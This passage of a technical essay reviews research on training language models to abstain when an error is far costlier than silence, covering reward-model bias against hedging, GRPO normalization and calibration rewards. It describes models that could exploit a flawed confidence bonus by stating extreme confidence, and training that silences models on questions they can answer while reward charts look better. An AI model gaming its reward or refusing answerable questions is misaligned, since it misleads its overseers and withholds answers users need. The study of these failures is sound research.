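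Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, explain this kind of failure by comparing RLHF to an election. When a model can't tell certain questions apart, RLHF works like a Borda count, in which each option gets points for its rank. Suppose the right dose is 200 mg with probability 0.6 and 300 mg with probability 0.4. A right answer ranks first and gets 2 points, an abstention gets 1, and a wrong answer gets none. On average, "200 mg" gets 1.2 points, "I don't know" gets 1 and "300 mg" gets 0.8, so "200 mg" wins however dangerous an overdose would be. Zhao and colleagues call abstention a compromise candidate, meaning one that never ranks first on any single question but can still be the best policy overall. They prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best one available.

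### How raters and reward models treat uncertainty

Raters also seem to dislike uncertain wording in itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that raters in public datasets of human comparisons chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. An early open reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

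Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one, but it should also prefer a hedged answer, whether right or wrong, to a plain wrong one. The table shows how often three of the models did so.

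| Reward model | Questions | Hedged right over plain wrong | Hedged wrong over plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | School mathematics | 26.5% | 0.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | PlausibleQA (facts) | 66.8% | 8.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | School mathematics | 47.1% | 3.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | PlausibleQA (facts) | 62.8% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | School mathematics | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | PlausibleQA (facts) | 77.7% | 62.6% |

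On mathematics, the leading model ranked a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one almost three-quarters of the time. Across all five models and four sets of questions, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The AllenAI model did much better on PlausibleQA, so the bias isn't inevitable.

The bias against hedging is also fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Skywork-Llama-8B then preferred the hedged right answer on mathematics 68.1% of the time, and its average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. But removing this bias doesn't teach the model how much harm an error does, and a hedged answer still gives the clinician a dose to act on.

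Abstention itself may fare worse than hedging. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of responses to questions that the supplied documents didn't answer. One response abstained and the other answered anyway. An older Skywork model scored the abstention higher in only 2% of pairs, when picking at random would give 50%. There were only about 50 pairs, so the true rate could be close to 10%. Two other specialist models scored the abstention higher in 32% and 50% of pairs.

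Training on suitable comparisons helped a lot. Franzone and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The share of pairs in which Ministral-8B favored the abstention rose from 30% to 78%. When the documents did contain the answer, the share in which it favored answering also rose, from 74% to 93%, so it hadn't simply learned to favor abstaining. Other models reached only 42% to 68% with the same training.

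In preference comparisons, abstentions tend to be shorter than answers, so a model may learn to respond to length instead of evidence. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote the legal examples to balance their lengths, Ministral-8B's accuracy on their legal test rose from 66% to 85%, though they had rewritten the test examples in the same way.

### What RLHF does to calibration

Even if RLHF taught the right λ, it could damage the model's estimate of p. The best-known evidence is still OpenAI's 2023 result for GPT-4, described earlier. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that result for the claim that RLHF hurts calibration, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

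Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied stated confidence in small models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached high and low confidence scores to identical responses, and the reward models gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions whether the response was good or bad. Ordinary RLHF generally made the models more accurate, but it raised their calibration error and lowered their AUC. The lower AUC is more serious because recalibration can't fix a poor ranking of answers by confidence.

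Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes. One trains the reward model to favor high confidence on the responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. In Llama3-8B, this reduced calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The other leaves the reward model alone and adds a bonus of

2 × (reward − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A response with a reward 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90%, and one with a reward 1 below average loses 0.8. This also reduced calibration error in their tests, but the formula has a flaw. The bonus is linear in s, so a model that fully exploited it would state 100% whenever it expected an above-average reward and 0% otherwise. Neither fix uses the truth of the answer, only the raters' choice or the reward model's score, so a fluent error that both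 accept will still earn a reward for confidence.

Some loss of calibration may be harmless. Kalai and colleagues note that calibration is part of why a pretrained model makes errors, so a model that has stopped inventing facts should be poorly calibrated in that sense. A clinic instead needs an accurate estimate of whether a particular answer is right. RLHF doesn't have to ruin that estimate, and at least one recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, tended to be underconfident in the authorship test described earlier. Current models go through so many kinds of training that we can learn little from these older experiments about how RLHF affects them.

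### Ways to supply the missing ratio

If a pharmacist rating answers thinks a dose is 95% likely to be right and still prefers "I don't know", she is treating an error as more than 19 times as bad as a right answer is good. We can learn something about λ from her choice, as from the doctors' decisions that Laidlaw and Russell study, but only if we also know the probability she had in mind. RLHF datasets don't usually record it. Suppose her λ is 99, so she approves only doses she thinks are more than 99% likely to be right. If the fluent answers she approves are right only 90% of the time, each loses 9 points on average, and the reward model learns to favor them.

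Raters also disagree about λ. If half of them have a λ of 9 and the other half 999, they will split evenly on whether an answer with a p of 0.95 is better than abstaining. They would split the same way if they all had a λ of 19 and chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of rater in such a mixture, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

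**Strength of preference.** Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. If someone would pay $1 to replace "I don't know" with the right dose and $99 to replace a wrong dose with "I don't know", λ is 99, regardless of how many raters agree. The researchers collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and raters reported that giving an amount made each judgment take only 6% to 10% longer. Models trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone.

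This is the only remedy here in which raters directly report the size of the difference, but it has weaknesses. The payments were hypothetical, and the fixed budget limits how extreme a ratio a rater can express. Raters still have to know which dose is wrong. They also aren't the patient, so their willingness to pay may leave out most of the harm.

A cheaper version has raters mark the preferred response as slightly or much better, and requires a larger gap in reward between the two responses when the label is "much better". Meta did this for Llama 2. Suppose the required margin is 1 for preferring a correct answer to an abstention and 3 for preferring an abstention to a wrong answer. With the agreement rates used above, the learned λ rises from 2.1 to only about 2.4. A developer could raise λ to 99 by choosing much larger margins, but the developer would then be setting its value instead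 of learning it from the raters.

Ordinary comparisons also use two responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, warns that scores for two domains aren't comparable if no training comparison connects them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing responses to different prompts. Raters could then judge a wrong dose to be worse than a wrong release date, although the size of the gap between their scores would still depend on how consistently raters made that judgment.

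Safe RLHF (2023) trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight on cost until the limit holds, and this weight plays the role of λ. But someone has to choose the limit, and the cost model also learns from comparisons, so it has the same trouble measuring how much worse one harm is than another. The method was designed to reduce harmful content, so raters would have to label factual errors as harms too.

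KTO, a 2024 training method, uses responses individually labeled "good" or "bad" instead of comparisons between responses, and lets developers weight the two labels differently. They could weight errors 99 times as heavily as correct answers, but with only two labels, they can't rank an abstention between a right answer and a wrong one.

Giving some comparisons extra weight may not change the rewards a Bradley–Terry model learns. Pukdee and colleagues show that the training loss is an average of mismatches, one for each pair of responses. A reward model that can match every pair therefore learns the same rewards however the pairs are weighted. If each comparison involving a wrong dose were repeated 99 times, the wrong dose's reward would stay where it was, 4.6 below the abstention's.

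Weights do affect the threshold if the reward model's only information about correctness is the probability that an answer is right. Giving comparisons with wrong answers a weight of 99 then raises the threshold from 55% to about 99.2%. This could be a practical way to teach caution, but the developer has to choose the weight and know which training answers are wrong.

**Written principles.** OpenAI ranks correct answers above silence and silence above errors. This ranking could make raters or an AI judge more consistent and counteract a dislike of abstention, but it doesn't set λ because it doesn't specify how much worse an error is than silence. A principle could instead state a number, such as "don't give a dose unless you are at least 99% sure". The instructions would then contain the ratio, and the developer would have to check that the judges applied it to the model's actual chance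 of being right.

### Whether the caution carries over

Training with a reward model that has the right λ could still produce a badly behaved assistant. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how far the biases they found carry over to models trained on those rewards. Franzone and colleagues likewise measured which responses their models favored but didn't measure what the models wrote when asked a question.

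The results on transfer are mixed. After training mostly on Australian criminal law and general examples, Ministral-8B improved by 16.2 points on questions about US housing law but by only 4.3 points on US bar exam questions, which could be chance. In both tests the model had to pick the better-supported answer, so the results don't show that abstention transfers. An assistant would also have to learn that its threshold for answering should differ between questions about an anesthetic and questions about a film, and then apply that to a drug absent from the training comparisons.

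Mohamadi and colleagues found that 11 frontier models responded weakly to stated penalties, which they attribute to the lack of a reliable learned policy for abstaining. This is plausible, but they tested finished models, so we can't tell from their results whether the cause was preference training, another training stage or poor estimates of p.

No one seems to have trained a model on human preferences about errors with a λ of 99 or more and then measured the confidence at which it starts to answer. A simple experiment could have two groups of raters compare the same answers about doses. One group would be told that an error is 9 times as bad as a right answer is good, and the other that it is 99 times as bad. Some raters in each group would have the answer key, and the rest would have to judge without knowing which answers were right.

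If the argument from the Bradley–Terry model is right, raters with the key would make nearly the same choices in both groups, and so produce nearly the same rewards. Raters without the key should produce different rewards, provided they notice when an answer is doubtful. The researchers could then test the trained models on new drugs. If the rewards for those drugs implied the right threshold but a model still answered when p was below it, the problem would be the model's estimate of p or how it generalized, and collecting better preferences for the original drugs would not fix it.

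## Can reinforcement learning with penalties for errors teach the threshold?

Human comparisons reveal little about λ, but a developer who can check answers automatically doesn't need to learn it from raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer sets the score for an error directly. However, the usual right-or-wrong reward never scores a guess, even a wrong one, below an abstention.

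This reward may make models less willing to abstain. On AbstentionBench, the collection of questions that call for abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often give a definite answer even when their reasoning expresses uncertainty. Mohamadi and colleagues cite this study among several in which RLVR-style training reduced abstention. The training questions may also be a cause. A program can only check answers to questions that have a correct answer, so models seldom see unanswerable questions during RLVR.

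### A reward with three outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. One reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The other, a three-outcome reward with λ = 1, gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

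| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Both versions used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. If one response is wrong and another abstains, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. The three-outcome reward scores the abstention one point higher. If a third response is correct, it scores higher still, and training favors answering. During training, abstention rose in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained a correct answer.

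On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, the three-outcome model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other models were wrong on nearly all of them. The model still answered questions that it could get right. On school mathematics, which was not in its training data, it abstained only 2.7% of the time, and its accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 83.0% before training.

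At λ = 1, the threshold is only 50% confidence. Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, keeping the other two scores at +1 and −1. An abstention reward of r puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2, so these versions correspond to λ = 1/3 and λ = 3. Abstention rose from 15% with a reward of −0.5 to 24% with 0 and 34% with +0.5. Wei and colleagues call the 34% rate excessive, but they scored every version at λ = 1. When scored at λ = 3, the +0.5 version gains 3.1 points per 100 questions, while the zero-reward version loses 1.6.

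### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tried larger penalties in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty λ. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 other problems. The last column shows the λ above which never answering would score higher than the model.

| λ in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Silence is better above |
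|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.44% | λ ≈ 8 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | λ ≈ 14 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | λ ≈ 14 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.23% | λ ≈ 16 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | λ ≈ 23 |

The models responded to the penalty in the right direction and by sensible amounts. The model trained with an error penalty of λ = 10 gave 19 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the λ = 5 model, and about 2.5 fewer wrong ones. That difference raises the score if each error loses 10 points but lowers it if each error loses 5. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same pattern on medical exam questions, including a set not used in training. But at λ = 99, even the most cautious model on MATH would lose about 209 points per 100 questions.

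They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model has to work out which of five to seven inhabitants are knights. With λ at 0, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With λ at 1, fewer than 2% were wrong. It then abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

With the error penalty λ at 20, the model abstained on every puzzle, for a score of 0. Training had failed to find a much better policy, since the model trained with λ at 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle at a penalty of 20. Around step 80, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. Training stopped at step 312, so the λ = 20 model might also have recovered with more time.

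Some abstentions that look needless are correct at these penalties. At λ = 10, the threshold is 90.9%, so the model followed the rule when it always declined a puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved in 87.5% of attempts. Its abstentions on another puzzle are harder to defend, since it declined in 72% of attempts and the λ = 0 model solved that puzzle every time. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% of the explanations were about time or effort, such as "This is taking too long." The models were prompted to say "I don't know" if they couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, so they may have learned partly to recognize long problems, which is useful only when they also get those problems wrong.

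### How training can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty can lead to silence. Let s be the probability that a model answers a question instead of abstaining. Its expected score is

s × [p − (1 − p)λ]

A model doesn't store s directly. It computes an unrestricted number v and converts it to a probability with s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training changes v in proportion to the slope of the expected score, which is

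s(1 − s) × [p − (1 − p)λ]

The bracket has the right sign, positive when p is above the threshold and negative when it is below. But the factor in front shrinks as the model stops answering, because a model that almost never answers almost never receives feedback that an answer was right. The factor falls from 0.25 when s, the probability of answering, is 0.5 to about 0.001 when s is 0.001.

One might expect the β term described earlier, which pulls a model back toward its original behavior, to prevent silence. If the original model had the value v₀, the pull on v is

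−β × s(1 − s) × (v − v₀)

The reward and the pull contain the same factor, so they weaken together. A different measure of distance would keep the pull strong because it treats a model that never answers as infinitely far from one that does, but RLHF doesn't normally use it.

This explains why a silent model stays silent. A model would stop answering questions it can solve because all questions share its parameters. Suppose λ is 9, half of the training questions have a p of 0.95 and the other half have a p of 0.3. Answering an easy question gains 0.5 on average, and answering a hard one loses 6. If training can only make the model more or less willing to answer in general, the larger losses on hard questions make it less willing to answer the easy ones too. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate v for each question would not collapse. It would settle close to the correct threshold.

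A model that answers every question starts with a negative average reward, which rises toward 0 as the model stops answering. A developer who watches only the usual chart of reward during training therefore sees steady improvement and misses that the model is going silent.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mix of questions it could mostly answer and questions it mostly couldn't. The first token of each reply had to signal either an answer or a refusal. They tracked 500 separate questions the model could solve. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

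In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then its median probability of answering climbed back to 1.0.

Collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average, which is the case whenever the average p is below the threshold. At λ = 99, that includes any training set where the model is right less than 99% of the time, and so almost any set worth training on. But collapse isn't certain even then. On MATH, the λ = 0 model would have lost about 26 points per 100 questions by answering everything with λ set to 10, yet the λ = 10 model still answered two-thirds of the problems. A model that reasons at length may be able to separate easy questions from hard ones better than Che and colleagues' theory assumes. Their experiments also limited the decision to one token, and they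 haven't tested refusals in free text.

### How group normalization erases the penalty

A second failure comes from the arithmetic of GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. He and colleagues show what the division does when a group contains only two different rewards.

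H is the higher reward, L is the lower reward, d is the difference H − L, and ρ is the share of responses that earn H.

1. The mean is ρH + (1 − ρ)L, so the better responses lie (1 − ρ)d above it and the worse ones lie ρd below it.
2. The variance is ρ(1 − ρ)²d² + (1 − ρ)ρ²d², which simplifies to ρ(1 − ρ)d². The standard deviation is therefore d√(ρ(1 − ρ)).
3. Dividing cancels d. The advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the better responses and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the worse ones.

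The penalty λ appears only in d, which cancels, so λ doesn't affect the advantages. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whether λ is 1 or 99.

The damage is clearest when a model rarely answers. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is √7, or 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. On average, these advantages push the model toward answering whenever p, its chance of being right, is above 50%. Che and colleagues say that normalization has replaced the chosen penalty with a penalty of 1. They confirmed this with λ at 1, 4 and 9, training only a small answer-or-abstain component on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

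When answers are more common, groups can contain all three outcomes, so normalization preserves some information about λ. If p is between 50% and the threshold, normalization pushes a model that rarely answers toward answering more, but the penalty pushes it back once it answers often. The model settles at answering roughly one time in G, so the number of samples determines how often it answers when it should abstain.

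When a group contains right answers, abstentions and errors, a high penalty can leave little reason to prefer answering over abstaining. In a group with four right answers, three abstentions and one error, the advantage at λ = 1 is 0.90 for a right answer and −0.54 for an abstention. At λ = 99, the single error increases the standard deviation used to scale the rewards so much that a right answer gets 0.39 and an abstention 0.36.

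### One model that follows a stated target

With normalization, a single model can hardly learn to adjust to a λ given in the prompt. Jiayun Wu and colleagues tried this with Explicit Risk Thresholding, which draws a random confidence target for each training example and sets the penalty to match. The model's error rate barely depended on the target. A study by He and colleagues reproduced the failure and found that groups with three different rewards were rare and became rarer during training.

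Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), makes three changes. First, it subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty again produces a larger update. Second, it keeps the highest targets from dominating training by multiplying all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, the rescaling described earlier, where t is the target. At a target of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 and −9 when b is 0, and 0.1 and −0.9 when b is 1. Third, it raises b gradually from 0 to 1, which gives the model a strong signal early and smaller, steadier updates later.

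He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions with targets from 0 to 0.9, and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded much more clearly to the target than most models did to a penalty stated in a prompt. But 81% is well short of the 90% target, and at λ = 9 answers with that accuracy lose an average of 0.9 points each.

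The shortfall depends on the subject. Averaged over all targets, accuracy never fell short on the two easier mathematics sets, but it fell 38 points short on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where the model would have scored higher by never answering. A larger model with 30 billion parameters had almost no shortfall when all the questions were pooled, but still fell 37 points short on SimpleQA. A model can often detect a calculation error from its own working, but has less evidence to go on when it recalls a date incorrectly.

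On difficult competition mathematics, He and colleagues raised the target accuracy in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95, which corresponds to a λ of 19. Abstention rose fairly smoothly, and accuracy generally met the target, even above 0.9, a range the model had not been trained on.

Removing parts of the method supports their explanation. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention curves for different targets nearly overlapped. The curves also overlapped with b fixed at 1, and with b fixed at 0 they separated early but swung sharply. Yet the average test scores were similar for every b they tried, so those averages are a poor measure of whether a model follows its target. The schedule would also be harder to extend to λ = 99, because at a target of 0.99 the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.01 during training.

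### Training an honest confidence report

The other fix removes abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and software withholds the answer if the confidence is below the threshold. Since every response contains an answer, every response gets a grade, and the model can't fall into a cycle of abstaining more and more often.

The reward has to make honesty the best policy. Suppose a model reports confidence c and loses points equal to its Brier score, the squared difference between c and the outcome. The expected loss is

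p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on c, so the model loses least by reporting c = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The linear bonus that Leng and colleagues added to RLHF is not proper.

The Brier score can't be the whole reward. A model that accurately reports its probability p of being correct loses p(1 − p) on average. This loss is 0.21 when p is 0.3 and 0 when p is 0, so on hard questions the model could increase its reward by giving a worse answer and reporting that it was certainly wrong. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), by Damani and colleagues, therefore adds a reward for being correct. If correctness has a weight of 1, the model earns p² on average, so better answers always earn more. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1, because p² is almost flat near 0 and the model would earn little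 for starting to improve on questions it always gets wrong.

They used a weight of 2 to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that the penalty had silenced, on the same mixture of questions. Its coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy and calibration improved. They read the model's confidence from its activations with a simple probe, so the result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

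Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with their specialized models on MATH. They released an RLCR answer if its stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). Each group of three figures gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| λ | RLCR with a threshold | Model trained at that λ | Advantage of the second, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3%, 7.4%, 5.3% | 87.6%, 6.3%, 6.1% | 1.5 points |
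| 5 | 80.9%, 5.8%, 13.3% | 81.8%, 5.2%, 13.0% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 42.7%, 2.6%, 54.7% | 62.9%, 2.8%, 34.4% | 18.6 points |

The large gap at λ = 10 may come partly from rounding. He and colleagues found that their own RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 10%. If the model on MATH rounded in much the same way, a threshold of 90.9% would have rejected every answer marked 90%, including many correct ones. A probe or a finer confidence score might recover some of those correct answers.

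The comparison by He and colleagues had no clear winner. Averaged over all targets and questions, RLCR scored higher than RLEC with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) but lower with the 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 against 0.261). At equal coverage, the larger models had similar error rates.

The Brier score also gives little incentive for precision near certainty. A model that reports 99% when p is 95% loses only 0.04², or 0.0016, although a clinic with a λ of 99 would lose an average of 4 points on each such answer. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, would deduct about 0.041 for the same exaggeration. It may suit high penalties better, but its penalty is infinite if the model reports 100% and is wrong, so training would need to cap reported confidence below 100%.

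### More caution without a threshold

Other experiments made models more cautious without teaching them to follow λ. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning in four ways, three times each. In all four, the prompt stated a confidence threshold of 60%, 75% or 90%, and training used the bounded penalty, which gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The four methods differed in how many responses the algorithm compared, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt.

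Before training, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. Afterward it answered between 28% and 46%, depending on the method, and got 22% to 31% of those wrong. Training raised its average score substantially, from −0.141 to between −0.027 and 0.009, but a calibrated confidence filter on the untrained model scored 0.024, and the trained selector described earlier scored 0.042.

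None of the differences between the four methods was reliable. Matching the penalty to the prompt seemed to help most, by 0.036, but the 99% interval was −0.022 to 0.084, and one of the three runs showed the opposite effect. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 points with a matching penalty and by 2.2 points with a fixed one, so the small response can't be attributed to matching.

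Terven and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalization doesn't explain their result. They point to a related problem. With the bounded penalty, raising the threshold by 0.1 lowers the reward for both right and wrong answers by 0.1, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the change when every response in the group is an answer. Their reward is the one RLEC uses when b is 1, and RLEC failed to separate targets when He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout. Terven and colleagues' runs were also small, with 504 questions each and replies of at most 32 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

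Zhang and colleagues varied the abstention reward in TruthRL, training a separate Qwen2.5-7B model for each value. At a reward of −1, the same as for an error, the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little at −0.75, −0.5 and 0. The drop came far too early, because a reward of −0.9 sets the threshold at 5%, and a model following the rule would still answer almost any question.

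A jump like this would be expected from GRPO because it normalizes rewards within each group of answers. In a group with only errors and abstentions, an abstention gets the same advantage whether it scores 0.1 or 1 more than an error. Training therefore pushes toward abstaining just as strongly when it is slightly better than being wrong as when it is much better. In a broader test with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine combinations of model and questions. Wei and colleagues found that abstention changed by 18 points over the same range, so the effect isn't uniform. However, they tested only one model on one set of questions with retrieved documents.

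Zhang and colleagues also examined what the three-outcome reward adds. Of the questions that TruthRL models declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. When the original model abstained based on semantic entropy at the same coverage, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL models made fewer errors overall because they answered better, not because they chose better when to abstain. At the same coverage, the accuracy-trained models with refitted probes, described earlier, made slightly fewer errors than TruthRL models (26.0% against 27.4%).

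### Separate models, one adjustable model or an external threshold

| Approach | Study | Largest λ in training | Effect of raising λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per λ | Wei and colleagues | 3 | Abstention rose from 15% to 34% |
| One model per λ | Zhang and colleagues | 3 | Coverage usually changed by less than 5 points |
| One model per λ | Mohamadi and colleagues | 20 on puzzles, 10 on MATH | Abstention rose from 0% to 34% on MATH |
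| One adjustable model | Mohamadi and colleagues | 10 | Abstention rose by 8 points on MATH |
| One adjustable model | He and colleagues | 9 | Abstention rose from 19% to 49% |
| One adjustable model | Terven and colleagues | 9 | Coverage fell by about 2 points |
| RLCR and an external threshold | Mohamadi and colleagues | None in training, 10 in use | Abstention rose from 0% to 55% on MATH |

A separate model for each λ gave the strongest trained response on MATH, but a clinic that revises its λ from 10 to 20 then has to train a new model. An assistant that handles both film trivia and drug doses needs several models and a way to choose between them.

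One adjustable model would be more practical, and RLEC is good evidence that it is possible. But He and colleagues' explanation of earlier failures is incomplete, because Mohamadi and colleagues trained their adjustable model without dividing by the standard deviation and it still responded only weakly to the penalty. A model trained at a fixed λ of 3.6, the average of the penalties, did slightly better, as if the adjustable model had mostly learned to treat the changing penalty as noise. Their training set was much smaller than He and colleagues', which may partly explain the weak response.

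With an external threshold, a developer can train for accuracy as usual, fit the confidence signal afterward and change λ at any time. This seems the better starting point for a clinic with a λ of 99, although the results on MATH suggest that an external threshold can withhold too many answers when the signal is coarse. The clinic could also add a selector to a model that already abstains. The selector can withhold more answers but can't restore those the model declined to give, which matters less when λ is high.

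None of these experiments trained a model with λ above 20. One reason to expect trouble at λ = 99 is that errors become too rare to learn from. At that penalty, an answer with p = 0.98 should lose about 1 point on average, while one with p = 0.999 should gain about 0.9. But if eight answers are sampled at p = 0.98, all eight are correct 85% of the time, and the group then looks the same as one sampled at p = 0.999. When an error does appear, its penalty of 99 can outweigh everything else in the update.

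Grading mistakes are the other reason, since a high penalty magnifies their effect in training as it does in tests. On MATH, the automatic grader rejected 1.17% of the λ = 0 model's responses only because of notation, such as a different command for typesetting the same fraction. With λ at 99, a model that solved every problem correctly but wrote fractions that way would learn from this grader to abstain.

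## What does abstaining cost, and what can replace it?

Most of the calculations so far set a, the cost of abstaining, to 0. That is reasonable for a clinician who has a reference table at hand, reads it correctly and loses only the five minutes that a right answer would have saved. But a is often larger, and a threshold based on λ alone is then too high. The assistant can also often do something better than answer or decline, such as look up the dose itself.

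### What the user does next

Suppose that a user who gets no answer turns to another source, which is right with probability q and costs k in time and effort. If its errors do as much harm as the assistant's, abstaining is worth q − (1 − q)λ − k, and a is this amount with the sign reversed. Substituting it into the threshold formula gives a rule for when to answer:

p > q − k / (1 + λ)

The reference table is always right, so q is 1, and looking something up takes the time that a right answer saves, so k is 1. With λ at 99, the threshold is therefore 99%, as before. If the table is missing and the clinician asks a colleague who replies at once and is right 95% of the time, k is 0, a is 4 and the threshold is 95%. When k is 0, the threshold does not depend on λ. However harmful an error is, the assistant should answer if it is more likely to be right than the source the clinician would otherwise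 use.

Users don't all do the same thing, so a is an average. If 80% of them use the table and 20% trust a forum post that is right 90% of the time, the second group loses 9 points each, a is 1.8 and the threshold is 97.2%. Some users may also stop asking. If one abstention in 50 makes a clinician give up an assistant that would have earned her another 100 points, that adds 2 to a. (If the assistant's answers lose points on average, her departure is a gain.)

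Lei and colleagues penalize needless refusals in UtilityBench because the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. They varied this penalty from 0 to 64. The ranking of their 20 models hardly changed between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upward, where models that attempt more questions did better. A clinic comparing assistants may therefore need only a rough value for this penalty, unless silence is very harmful.

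### When silence does the harm

In an emergency, a can come close to λ. Suppose a patient has a seizure after an injection of local anesthetic. A trainee with no reference table or senior colleague at hand asks the model for the dose of lipid emulsion, a treatment for anesthetic poisoning. The penalty is 99 for a wrong dose and 90 for no dose, because the untreated patient may die. The model should therefore answer if p is above (99 − 90)/100, or 9%. If p is 0.3, the expected score for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 99 = −69, which is better than the −90 for abstaining.

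An assistant that simply became more cautious as the stakes rose would stay silent here, even though a right answer is 91 points better than silence and an error is only 9 points worse.

The low threshold depends on the trainee having no alternative. If a phone call would get the right dose at a cost of 5 in lost time, a falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 95%. If p is 0.3, the assistant should then tell the trainee to call.

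### The value of a check

With p at 0.95, λ at 99 and a at 0, answering is worth −4.0 and abstaining is worth 0. Suppose the assistant can run a perfect check that lowers the payoff by k, then give the answer if it is right and abstain if it is wrong. This is worth 0.95 − k, so checking is better than abstaining if k is less than 0.95, which is almost the whole value of a right answer.

| p | Answering | Abstaining | Perfect check, before its cost | Most that the check is worth |
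|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −49 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | −4.0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
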